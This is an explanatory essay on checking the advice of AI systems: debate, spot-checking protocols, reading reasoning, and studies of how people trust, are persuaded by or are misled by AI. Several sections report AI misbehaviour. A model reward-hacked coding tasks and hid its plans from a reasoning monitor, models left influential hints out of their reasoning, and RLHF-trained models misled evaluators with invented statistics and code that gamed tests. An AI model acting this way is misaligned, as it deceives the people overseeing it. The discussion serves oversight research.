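*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) partly fixes a weakness in the original theorem, which allowed both debaters unlimited computing power. It shows that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of work, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power. One debater writes out the whole calculation, including any human judgements it needs, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge then checks only that step. This works if the task can be broken down into steps that people could in principle check one at a time. It would not help someone who had only a hunch that a treatment was safe and could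 not say how to establish it.

The next version, *prover-estimator debate* (2025), deals with obfuscation more directly. One adviser, the prover, still divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each instead of having to identify the false one, and the prover has to show that a probability is too high or too low. Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, and the estimator can tell that one is wrong but can't identify it. It can give every step a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, it can't show that any of those probabilities is mistaken.

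The guarantee does not cover some honest arguments, because it requires the honest side to have a *stable* argument, whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. In a chain of 1,000 independent steps that must all be right, lowering each step's probability from 100 to 99.9 per cent lowers the conclusion's from 100 to about 37 per cent. The honest side would therefore need a different kind of argument, perhaps one with several separate lines of evidence. Scientists often have such arguments for well-established facts but may not have one for an entirely new treatment.

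### Whether debate helps real judges

In the 2018 paper's first experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two AI debaters chose them to support opposing answers. The debaters could not lie about the colour of a pixel, which made their task unusually easy to police.

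Later experiments used language. Khan, Hughes and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), gave judges questions with two possible answers about short stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. When a weaker language model was the judge, accuracy rose from 48 to 76 per cent. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is encouraging because better AI systems are likely to be more persuasive.

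A judge in that position should benefit from almost any information about the story, so debate should also be compared with a single adviser. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with human debaters. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 74 per cent of the time with a single adviser and 84 per cent with debate. Rahman and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage of about 10 per cent when people with strong prior opinions judged claims about COVID-19.

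Debate has done less well when the judge already has all the relevant information. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested it with AI judges on mathematics, programming, logic and other tasks. Judges generally did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but the results of this second comparison were mixed on the other tasks.

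The research group would have both kinds of disagreement. An adviser could quote the relevant page in a dispute over what a published trial had found, but would have no page to quote in a dispute over whether an unfamiliar protein would provoke an immune reaction in ten years. The models in these experiments are also far weaker than those of late 2026, and neither side was trying to get the judge to accept a dangerous design it had prepared for them. In the best of these results, people still chose the wrong answer 12 per cent of the time.

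### Spot-checking a single adviser

Debate needs two advisers of equal ability, one of them truthful. Chen and colleagues sought a method that needs only one adviser. Cryptographers have known since the early 1990s that a single, untrusted adviser can prove the result of a huge calculation to a weak checker, but their methods require every step of the calculation to be a known mathematical operation. Asking a doctor whether something looks safe doesn't qualify, because the checker can see the doctor's answer but has no formula for it.

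Chen and colleagues treat the doctor as a black box that the adviser and the checker can both consult. Suppose an AI has written a contract of 10,000 passages, and a lawyer could judge any one of them but can't afford to read them all. The adviser claims that the contract as a whole is sound, according to an agreed rule for combining the 10,000 judgements. The version that relies on cryptography works as follows:

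1. The adviser writes down every question it would put to the lawyer and the lawyer's answer, and sends the checker a short digital fingerprint of the list. After that it cannot change the list without being caught.
2. It proves, by an existing cryptographic method, that it has a list that matches the fingerprint and that these questions and answers lead to the result it claims.
3. The checker picks a few positions on the list at random, and the adviser reveals what is written there.
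4. The checker puts those questions to the real lawyer and rejects the result if any answer differs.

The method depends on *robustness*, which means that the result would stay the same if a small fraction ε of the answers were wrong. An adviser can therefore change the result only by falsifying more than that fraction. If the checker tests 2/ε answers, the chance of missing all the false ones is at most

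(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ 1/e² ≈ 13.5 per cent

If ε is 1 per cent, the lawyer has to judge 200 passages instead of 10,000. Doing this three times with new random choices takes 600 judgements and cuts the chance of missing the fraud to about 0.25 per cent. The number of judgements depends on ε, not on the length of the contract, so a contract with a million passages would take no more.

This guarantee assumes that the adviser cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that holds even against an adviser with unlimited computing power, but the checker has to do more work, and has to ask more questions if some of them depend on the answers to others. If a polynomial of fairly low degree describes all the black box's answers, another version needs only one question. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so one test at a random point is very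 likely to expose a false one. Chen and colleagues suggest using this version for databases, which can be converted into such a polynomial. Nobody has shown that human judgement has anything like this structure.

Robustness is the hard condition to meet in medicine. If a single hidden clause among the 10,000 could ruin the client, ε has to be less than one in 10,000, and the formula requires more than 20,000 checks, which is more work than reading the whole contract. A treatment that is safe except for one lethal interaction with a common drug has the same problem. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) that no method of this kind works for every calculation, essentially because some results depend on every answer being right. Debate may work better in such cases, because a capable opponent would point the judge to the ruinous clause.

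Chen and colleagues argue that many tasks could be made robust by rephrasing each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. If each of three doctors makes an independent mistake 10 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. But if all three learned the same mistaken theory, asking all of them doesn't help. The proof guarantees only that the adviser has reported human judgement faithfully, so a plan that would fool most doctors would pass.

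The checker must also have a description of the task, even if carrying it out would take too long. This rules out the research group's original request, since nobody in the group could write down the steps for designing the treatment. The group could still write a procedure for reviewing a treatment, such as a list of questions about toxicity and how to weigh the answers, and ask the adviser to prove that it had followed that procedure. Chen and colleagues list tasks that people don't know how to do as an open problem. They have not yet tested any of their methods in practice.

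### Reading the adviser's reasoning

Another method is to read the adviser's reasoning, which the methods so far treat as hidden. Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check it for signs of trouble. If the treatment design left out a serious side effect, for example, the reasoning might show that the adviser knew about it and thought the group would prefer not to hear.

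OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model that cheated on programming tasks often stated its plan openly in its reasoning. A weaker model that read this reasoning caught much more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised the model for stating such plans, it learned to leave them out but went on cheating, so its reasoning would now mislead anyone who still relied on it as a check.

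Models also leave things out of their reasoning without any such pressure. Anthropic (2025) gave models questions with a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. When the hint was not mentioned, a reader would see a plausible argument for the answer but not the hint that had changed it.

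Developers' reports from 2026 give reasons both to trust and to doubt a model's written reasoning as a check on its answers. OpenAI found that reasoning models were much worse at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning than in their answers, even when instructed to, which suggests that they would struggle to hide a plan there. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed some models' reasoning to the system that rewarded them during part of their training. Such exposure could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. The error may have had little effect, but it shows that a developer can weaken this check by accident.

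Suspicious reasoning deserves more weight as evidence than innocent-looking reasoning. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are deceptive, and reading the AI's reasoning exposes 6 of them with no false alarms. Of the 94 answers that still seem innocent, 4 are deceptive, or about 4 per cent. Reading the reasoning is worthwhile because it cuts the rate by more than half, but if the AI had learned to keep its plans out of the text, the rate would still be 10 per cent.

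The asker often cannot read the model's reasoning. OpenAI published ten summaries of its model's reasoning alongside its 722 manuscripts. A summary can help a mathematician follow a proof, but somebody has to check the summary too, and it may omit the detail that would have revealed a deception.

### When the reviewer needs what the attacker wants

Each of these methods works better when the checker can see more of the answer, so mathematicians ask AI companies to publish everything. The same openness could be disastrous when the answer involves dangerous biology. To check whether a modified virus is safe to use as a vaccine, a reviewer might need its full sequence, the reason for each change and the evidence of how it behaves. All of that might also help someone make the virus more harmful. But a reviewer who gets only a vague summary can't check the answer, and a strategic adviser could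 hide a flaw in the details left out.

The usual compromise is to show the details to a few vetted reviewers. Adding reviewers makes them more likely to catch a flaw but also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a given flaw and a 1 per cent chance of leaking the design. With five reviewers, there is a 17 per cent chance that all of them miss the flaw and a 5 per cent chance that at least one leaks the design. With twenty, the chance of missing the flaw falls to less than 0.1 per cent, but the chance of a leak rises to 18 per cent. Dividing the design among the reviewers would reduce the damage from any one leak, but nobody would then check how the parts worked together.

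Relying on selected reviewers has other drawbacks. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted advised AI companies not to give selected people early access to results. The panel's reasons included unequal access, biased selection and the danger that a company would use the reviewers' reputations to make its results seem more credible. In mathematics, these are good reasons to publish the results instead. A biosecurity agency may be unable to publish, but it could reduce the bias by choosing the reviewers itself, paying one team to find faults, and reporting what share of planted faults that team caught.

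Publishing only a certificate that an answer is correct may still reveal the explanation behind it. The committee of physicists released the Lean code for the Yang-Mills result but withheld the written proof. Woit reports that within hours other groups were using AI agents to derive documents similar to the written proof from the code. A capable AI might likewise be able to turn a published formal proof that a dangerous design would work back into an explanation.

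Cryptography offers a way round this in principle. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, suppose a colour-blind reviewer has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. She puts them behind her back, secretly decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks an adviser whether she did. An adviser who can see the colours will always be right, while one who is guessing will be right about half the time and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 answers right in a row. After 20 correct answers, the reviewer can be almost certain that the balls are different colours, but she still doesn't know which is red.

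Zero-knowledge proofs can establish any claim that a computer could verify from a secret file, without revealing the file. *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) applies them to Lean, so that someone can show they have a valid proof of a theorem without revealing it. A supplier of synthetic DNA could use one to show that a screening program had found no match in a confidential sequence.

A zero-knowledge proof would show what the program reported about the sequence, but not that the sequence is safe. The program might fail to detect an unfamiliar danger. No program can yet correctly calculate what any given biological design will do in people, so there is no suitable statement for a zero-knowledge proof to prove. If the program were wrong, the proof's secrecy would be a disadvantage, because a reviewer who might have noticed the danger would never see the sequence.

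A check would also have to show that the material in the tube matches the file. For a similar problem in arms control, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) designed a way for an inspector to confirm that a nuclear warhead matches a reference warhead without learning how either is built. The inspector passes neutrons through each object onto detectors that the owner has secretly preset, so that a matching warhead produces a uniform result that reveals nothing about its design. An equivalent test for biology might one day confirm that the material in a tube matches the design that reviewers approved, but some of those reviewers would still have had to see the design.

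## How well people judge machine advice in practice

These checks protect people only if the person who receives bad advice rejects it. The case for oracles relies on the same person, who is free to refuse whatever the machine proposes. Researchers have run several large experiments on how well people decide when to refuse advice. Most participants were students or members of the public, so the results are weaker evidence about doctors, engineers and other trained professionals, who seem to make different mistakes with AI.

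### Patients who consult a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 people in Britain were asked to imagine they had a medical problem at home, such as a persistent headache. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

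When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

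People often gave the models too little information, and many ignored relevant conditions the models mentioned. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the first message left out information the model needed. The missing details came up later in only seven of those. Perhaps as a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations. Even on the most favourable reading of the figures, nearly half of the people whose model mentioned a relevant condition did not include one in their answer.

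People were also poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions people gave in their final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

Some of the advice was dangerous. Two people sent the model very similar descriptions of a type of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second person had no way of knowing that slightly different wording would have produced the right answer. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another, much more sensibly, held back a piece of information and used it later to test the conditions the model had suggested.

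The trial took place in the autumn of 2024, and today's models are much better. A model that interviewed patients as a doctor does could probably get the missing details. But Bean and colleagues doubt that better test scores alone will help, because their models' scores on medical exam questions poorly predicted how people would do with them. In several cases a model scored more than 80 per cent on questions about a condition while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the matching scenario right. Tests in which a language model played the patient were also a poor guide to how real people would do. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people, and did badly on different scenarios.

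### Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

Each person in the medical trial had at most two conversations and never learned whether the advice was right. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day might gradually notice that it is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The questions were hard enough that students who tried them beforehand averaged 47 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

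Participants answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers then measured how closely people followed its advice in the fifth.

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned whether to trust an adviser. An adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback they did not learn this, evidently because nothing in the conversations themselves showed that an adviser was unreliable. The adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the one that had always been right 38 per cent.

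This is discouraging for anyone who must wait long to learn whether advice was good. A person who asks a chatbot for directions finds out within minutes whether they were right, but the research group might wait years to learn whether its treatment causes harm. Until then, it would be in much the same position as the students who never saw the answers.

Feedback can also help a strategic adviser, which could give good advice until the day it set out to mislead. The first experiment included a similar case, in which 24 people heard an adviser that had been right four times in a row argue for a false answer. It shifted their confidence about as far as its final arguments did overall, true and false combined. The group is small, but the result is what one would expect if people judge an answer by the adviser's record.

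Jones and colleagues also found that people trusted the AI at first and lost that trust only when they saw it make mistakes. They trusted it more than they trusted human advisers (83 per cent against 65), although the humans were other participants, not experts. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and people who said they enjoyed thinking hard resisted best. The participants in at least the first experiment were all undergraduates, and five short conversations may not show how people treat an adviser they have used for years.

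### Persuasion and accuracy

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the AI was more persuasive than an ordinary person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 members of the public. In the first three of its four studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, without being told which, and rated it again. From the change in rating, the researchers subtracted the change they saw after a chat on a neutral subject.

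| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Many of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The coached debaters then had another eight hours to practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The practice did not make them significantly more persuasive. In the fourth study, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser.

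The AI's main advantage was how much it could say. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

Persuasiveness did not depend on whether the persuaders' claims were true. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. People could hardly tell which persuaders were inaccurate. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05. Some of the AI models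 were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a persuasive AI is not necessarily dishonest, but people could infer very little about an AI's honesty from having been persuaded by it.

Limiting the length of an adviser's answers, as the low-bandwidth oracle does, seems to work for political arguments and would give a reader time to check each claim. But the limit again rules out a full treatment design.

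Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for political opinions, which people have time to reconsider, but less so for a committee that has to approve a trial this week, because a change of mind months later might be too late.

The experts in this study did the persuading, so it does not show how easily experts are persuaded. The closest evidence is that the AI's lead over humans was a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue, 5.4 points compared with 7.0. But they were still members of the public, and the subject was politics, where there is often no right answer. An immunologist might well be harder to mislead with a false claim about the immune system.

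### Training a model to win approval

In their studies, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade. A model might also learn to persuade because developers reward it for answers people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to write answers that the second one scores highly.

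Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made wrong answers harder to catch. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. For the stories, they tried one task-specific source of ratings and one general one. They then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training.

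| Task | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific ratings | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Each question about a story had two possible answers, so evaluators who were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time did worse than chance. People approved the models' answers more often after training, but the answers were barely more accurate.

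The evaluators were more capable than most of the public. The 35 who judged answers about stories were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and the ten who judged programs were students with programming experience. They earned more for correct judgements, and those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. But they had only three minutes for a story of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) and ten minutes for a program.

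The trained models' answers misled people. Some contained invented statistics or quoted only the parts of the story that supported them. In programming, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the code had a good chance of passing. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same task passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests, but the untrained model's programs usually failed the evaluator's first test.

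A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on how much of this was due to RLHF. They examined the original code and found that the model being trained had seen only about the first tenth of a typical story, which was not enough to determine the answer in roughly 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The model that stood in for the human raters had not seen the story at all, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right, and the model being trained had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

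When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. Even when they cut the stories short again, the newer model did not show the original pattern, which suggests the original result was fragile. But they repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They still think that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people.

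The original study is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but its measurements of the evaluators are harder to dismiss. Even before the model's RLHF training, the evaluators, who were fairly skilled, accepted 30 to 47 per cent of the wrong answers. They were short of time, as are most people who check advice at work.

### Explanations, stated confidence and warnings

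Findings conflict on whether an explanation helps people who can't tell from an answer alone that it is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. In another experiment, people who saw an explanation by itself trusted it just as much when it did not reflect how the model had reached its answer as when it did.

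*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a case where explanations helped a great deal. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with one of four kinds of help.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed it when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
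| The AI's stated probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| A human expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60 per cent of the questions. Out of 100 questions, people who saw only its answer would have corrected 11 of its 40 mistakes but rejected 22 or 23 of its 60 right answers, so they would have done better to copy it every time. People with a language model's explanation would have corrected 19 mistakes and rejected only six or seven right answers, so they did better than the AI alone.

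A plausible reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains what a reader needs to test the argument. If the explanation misstates a sentence, a careful reader can check the original. As with debate, readers lose that help when they have no text to check. Even on the LSAT, people given the best explanations failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Showing people the AI's stated confidence had less effect. People who saw a probability corrected more mistakes than those who saw only the answer, but they also rejected more right answers, so their accuracy hardly changed. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* describes a similar result and explains it well. If an adviser gives ten answers and correctly says that each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the user knows that about two are probably wrong but not which two. Unless she can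 do better than 80 per cent by herself, she should still follow all ten. She can use the figure to decide when to look for more help or put off a decision, but not to identify the wrong answers.

Clues that point to a particular mistake look more promising. The same review reports that people relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources or inconsistencies. This fits the debate experiments, where an opposing adviser pointed human judges to the weak part of an argument. *PaperTrail* (2026) mentions a laboratory study in which highlighting the model's confidence helped people catch errors. But sources help only people who read them, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the evidence behind the links.

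Warnings are easier to add than any of these, but the evidence on them is also mixed. *PaperTrail* reports that simple disclaimers can be effective if they stay on the screen. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on scepticism and verification, lists a randomised trial titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*. The review also describes a study of 77 people whose chatbot had been given plausible falsehoods. Those who relied on it too much often didn't read the task properly and copied whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over the false information but accepted it anyway, so a general reminder to be careful might not have changed their minds.

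### Trained professionals

Professionals can compare the advice with their own knowledge, but Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which this helped less than one might expect. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than both groups. In the other, doctors diagnosed only marginally better with a language model than without one, and the model alone again did better than both groups.

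Unlike the patients in the trial, the doctors could describe a case properly and understand the reply. But if an AI alone does better than a doctor who can see its answer, she must be rejecting good advice, or failing to use it, more often than she corrects bad advice. Suppose the AI is right about 90 of 100 scans, and a radiologist overrules it on 15 of the 100. If she corrects 4 of its 10 mistakes but replaces 11 right answers with wrong ones, she ends up with 83 right.

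The more accurate an adviser is, the harder it is to improve on its answers by overruling it. In the LSAT experiment, the people who had a language model's explanation did better than the mediocre AI advising them. If they used an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time and kept the same habits, then out of 100 questions they would correct two or three of its five mistakes but reject about ten right answers, and finish with 87 correct instead of 95. They would probably learn to defer to it more, but then they would correct fewer of its mistakes.

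Average accuracy is the wrong measure when some mistakes are far worse than others. A reviewer who rejected ten sound treatments and two lethal ones recommended by an AI might be doing an excellent job, especially if the ten could be tested further. A hospital that judged her only by how often she was right would conclude that she should stop overruling the AI. The studies that Bean and colleagues cite show that professionals often add little to an AI's average performance, but not how often they would stop the worst answers, which are rare and may not come up in a study of ordinary cases.

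Neither study involved an AI that was trying to mislead. Such an AI would avoid the mistakes that experts know how to spot, though experts would still know better than laypeople what to test.

### Keeping checkers competent

People who check an AI's advice also need to keep their own skills. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of their 1,222 online participants access to GPT-5 while they solved problems. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and all participants tried three more problems alone.

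| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, without earlier AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved too few of the earlier problems, but a weak participant could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment tested people before the AI became available, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipped problems no longer was.

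How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent of users who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems by themselves. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had never had the AI. The researchers did not assign people to these groups, so another difference between them may explain part of the gap, but the groups had performed similarly on the first test.

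The participants were members of the public doing school exercises for a fixed payment, and nobody tested them again the next day. Those who lost the AI may have been annoyed, or may have missed some practice that the others got. The results don't show that a toxicologist would lose her skill after ten minutes with a chatbot. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study that raised the same concern about doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI, but other changes might account for what it found.

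Better machine advice could make people worse at checking it. People usually learn to recognise a bad design by working on designs themselves, and an excellent adviser removes much of the reason to do so. A senior chemist who trained before AI might keep most of her judgement for years, but her trainee might never acquire it, because the adviser would do the exercises she learned from. If both then approved a harmful treatment, the hospital's records would still show that two qualified people had checked it.

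An organisation could have its checkers do some cases unaided, and have them write down their own view before they see the adviser's. It could also plant known mistakes in the advice and tell the checkers afterwards which ones they missed. That would supply the feedback that Jones and colleagues' participants needed, without waiting for a patient to be harmed. But it would add time to every case, when the organisation bought the AI partly to save time, and checkers might learn to catch only the kinds of mistake that someone already knew how to plant.

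## Whether one can reasonably trust advice one cannot follow

A patient who takes a drug on her doctor's word may be acting sensibly even if she couldn't follow his reasons. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) says he believes that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself. Nobody lives long enough to examine the evidence for everything they believe, and he argues that someone who tried would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts.

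Hardwig argues that the patient has good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons for his advice. Her evidence is about the doctor, such as his training, rather than about the drug. Hardwig thinks this can be enough even if she could never understand the medical evidence, however long she studied. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, and that a patient should not read up on her illness and then diagnose herself.

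Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. The experimenters couldn't have revised the theory, and most theorists couldn't have run the experiment. He says that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

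This seems to allow the research group to accept a treatment design it does not understand. But Hardwig also says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. Somebody on the physics team could explain each number, whereas an AI might design a treatment that no person could explain. It is unclear whether the AI's internal calculations would count as having good reasons. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that philosophers do not yet have an adequate account of trust in science that relies on such systems.

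Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an expert's opinion if the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He thinks dishonesty matters less among equals, because they can test each other's arguments. If an AI knew far more than any person, even the best scientists would be in the layperson's position and would need to know whether it was honest.

### What a layperson can find out about an expert

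Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well they answer each other
- whether other experts agree
- what qualified judges think of the experts, including their formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's arguments are sound. She may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which Goldman takes as some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide to expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. A language model can reply fluently within seconds whether it is right or wrong, so the fact that it wins an argument with a layperson is very weak evidence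 of expertise. Objections the model leaves unanswered are more informative when they come from a rival system of similar ability.

The value of a second expert's agreement depends on how much likelier she is to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. Goldman's analysis uses the ratio

P(second agrees, given that the first is right) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first is wrong)

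Suppose the research group thinks its treatment has an even chance of being safe. It asks an adviser that approves 90 per cent of safe treatments and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. If the adviser approves this treatment, the odds that it is safe rise from even to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. If a second, independent adviser of the same quality also approved it, the odds would rise to 81 to 1, or almost 99 per cent. But a copy of the first adviser would approve the treatment whether or not the first was right, so the probability would stay at 90 per cent however many copies the group asked. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement is no further evidence for his opinion, even if he is usually right.

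Credentials are also harder to interpret when the expert is a machine. A medical student's examiners know more medicine than the student does, but nobody could examine an AI this way on subjects where it had surpassed everyone. Examiners could still ask it questions that people can answer. They would learn less from an AI's good score than from a person's, though, because a person who passes medical exams has usually also learned to question patients. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models' exam scores were a poor guide to how well their users did.

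Evidence about an adviser's interests is often easier for a layperson to get. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies also earn more when people trust their products, and they often run the tests meant to show whether that trust is justified. They have reason to prevent obvious failures, which drive customers away, but less reason to look for harms that nobody would trace back to the product. Tests paid for by somebody else therefore deserve more weight. The AI might also have aims of its own, which information about funding would not reveal.

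Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson can judge some past answers even in a subject she doesn't understand, because they become easy to check later. Few people could work out today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. The owner of a broken car can also tell whether a mechanic's repair worked. Track records are especially promising for AI, because a system can answer more questions in a day than a doctor answers in years.

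### Trusting a process because it is reliable

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to someone who does not know everything about it that is relevant to justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque if that person, given their nature, could not know all of this. Someone who understood a computer's hardware could explain every step of a program that printed a greeting, but most scientific simulations have so many steps, and run so fast, that no group of people could follow them. Humphreys was writing about simulations, but large language models also fit his description.

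Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that people can trust the results of a process they cannot follow if the process is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true results. They borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make a good one tomorrow, and the drinker doesn't need to know how it works.

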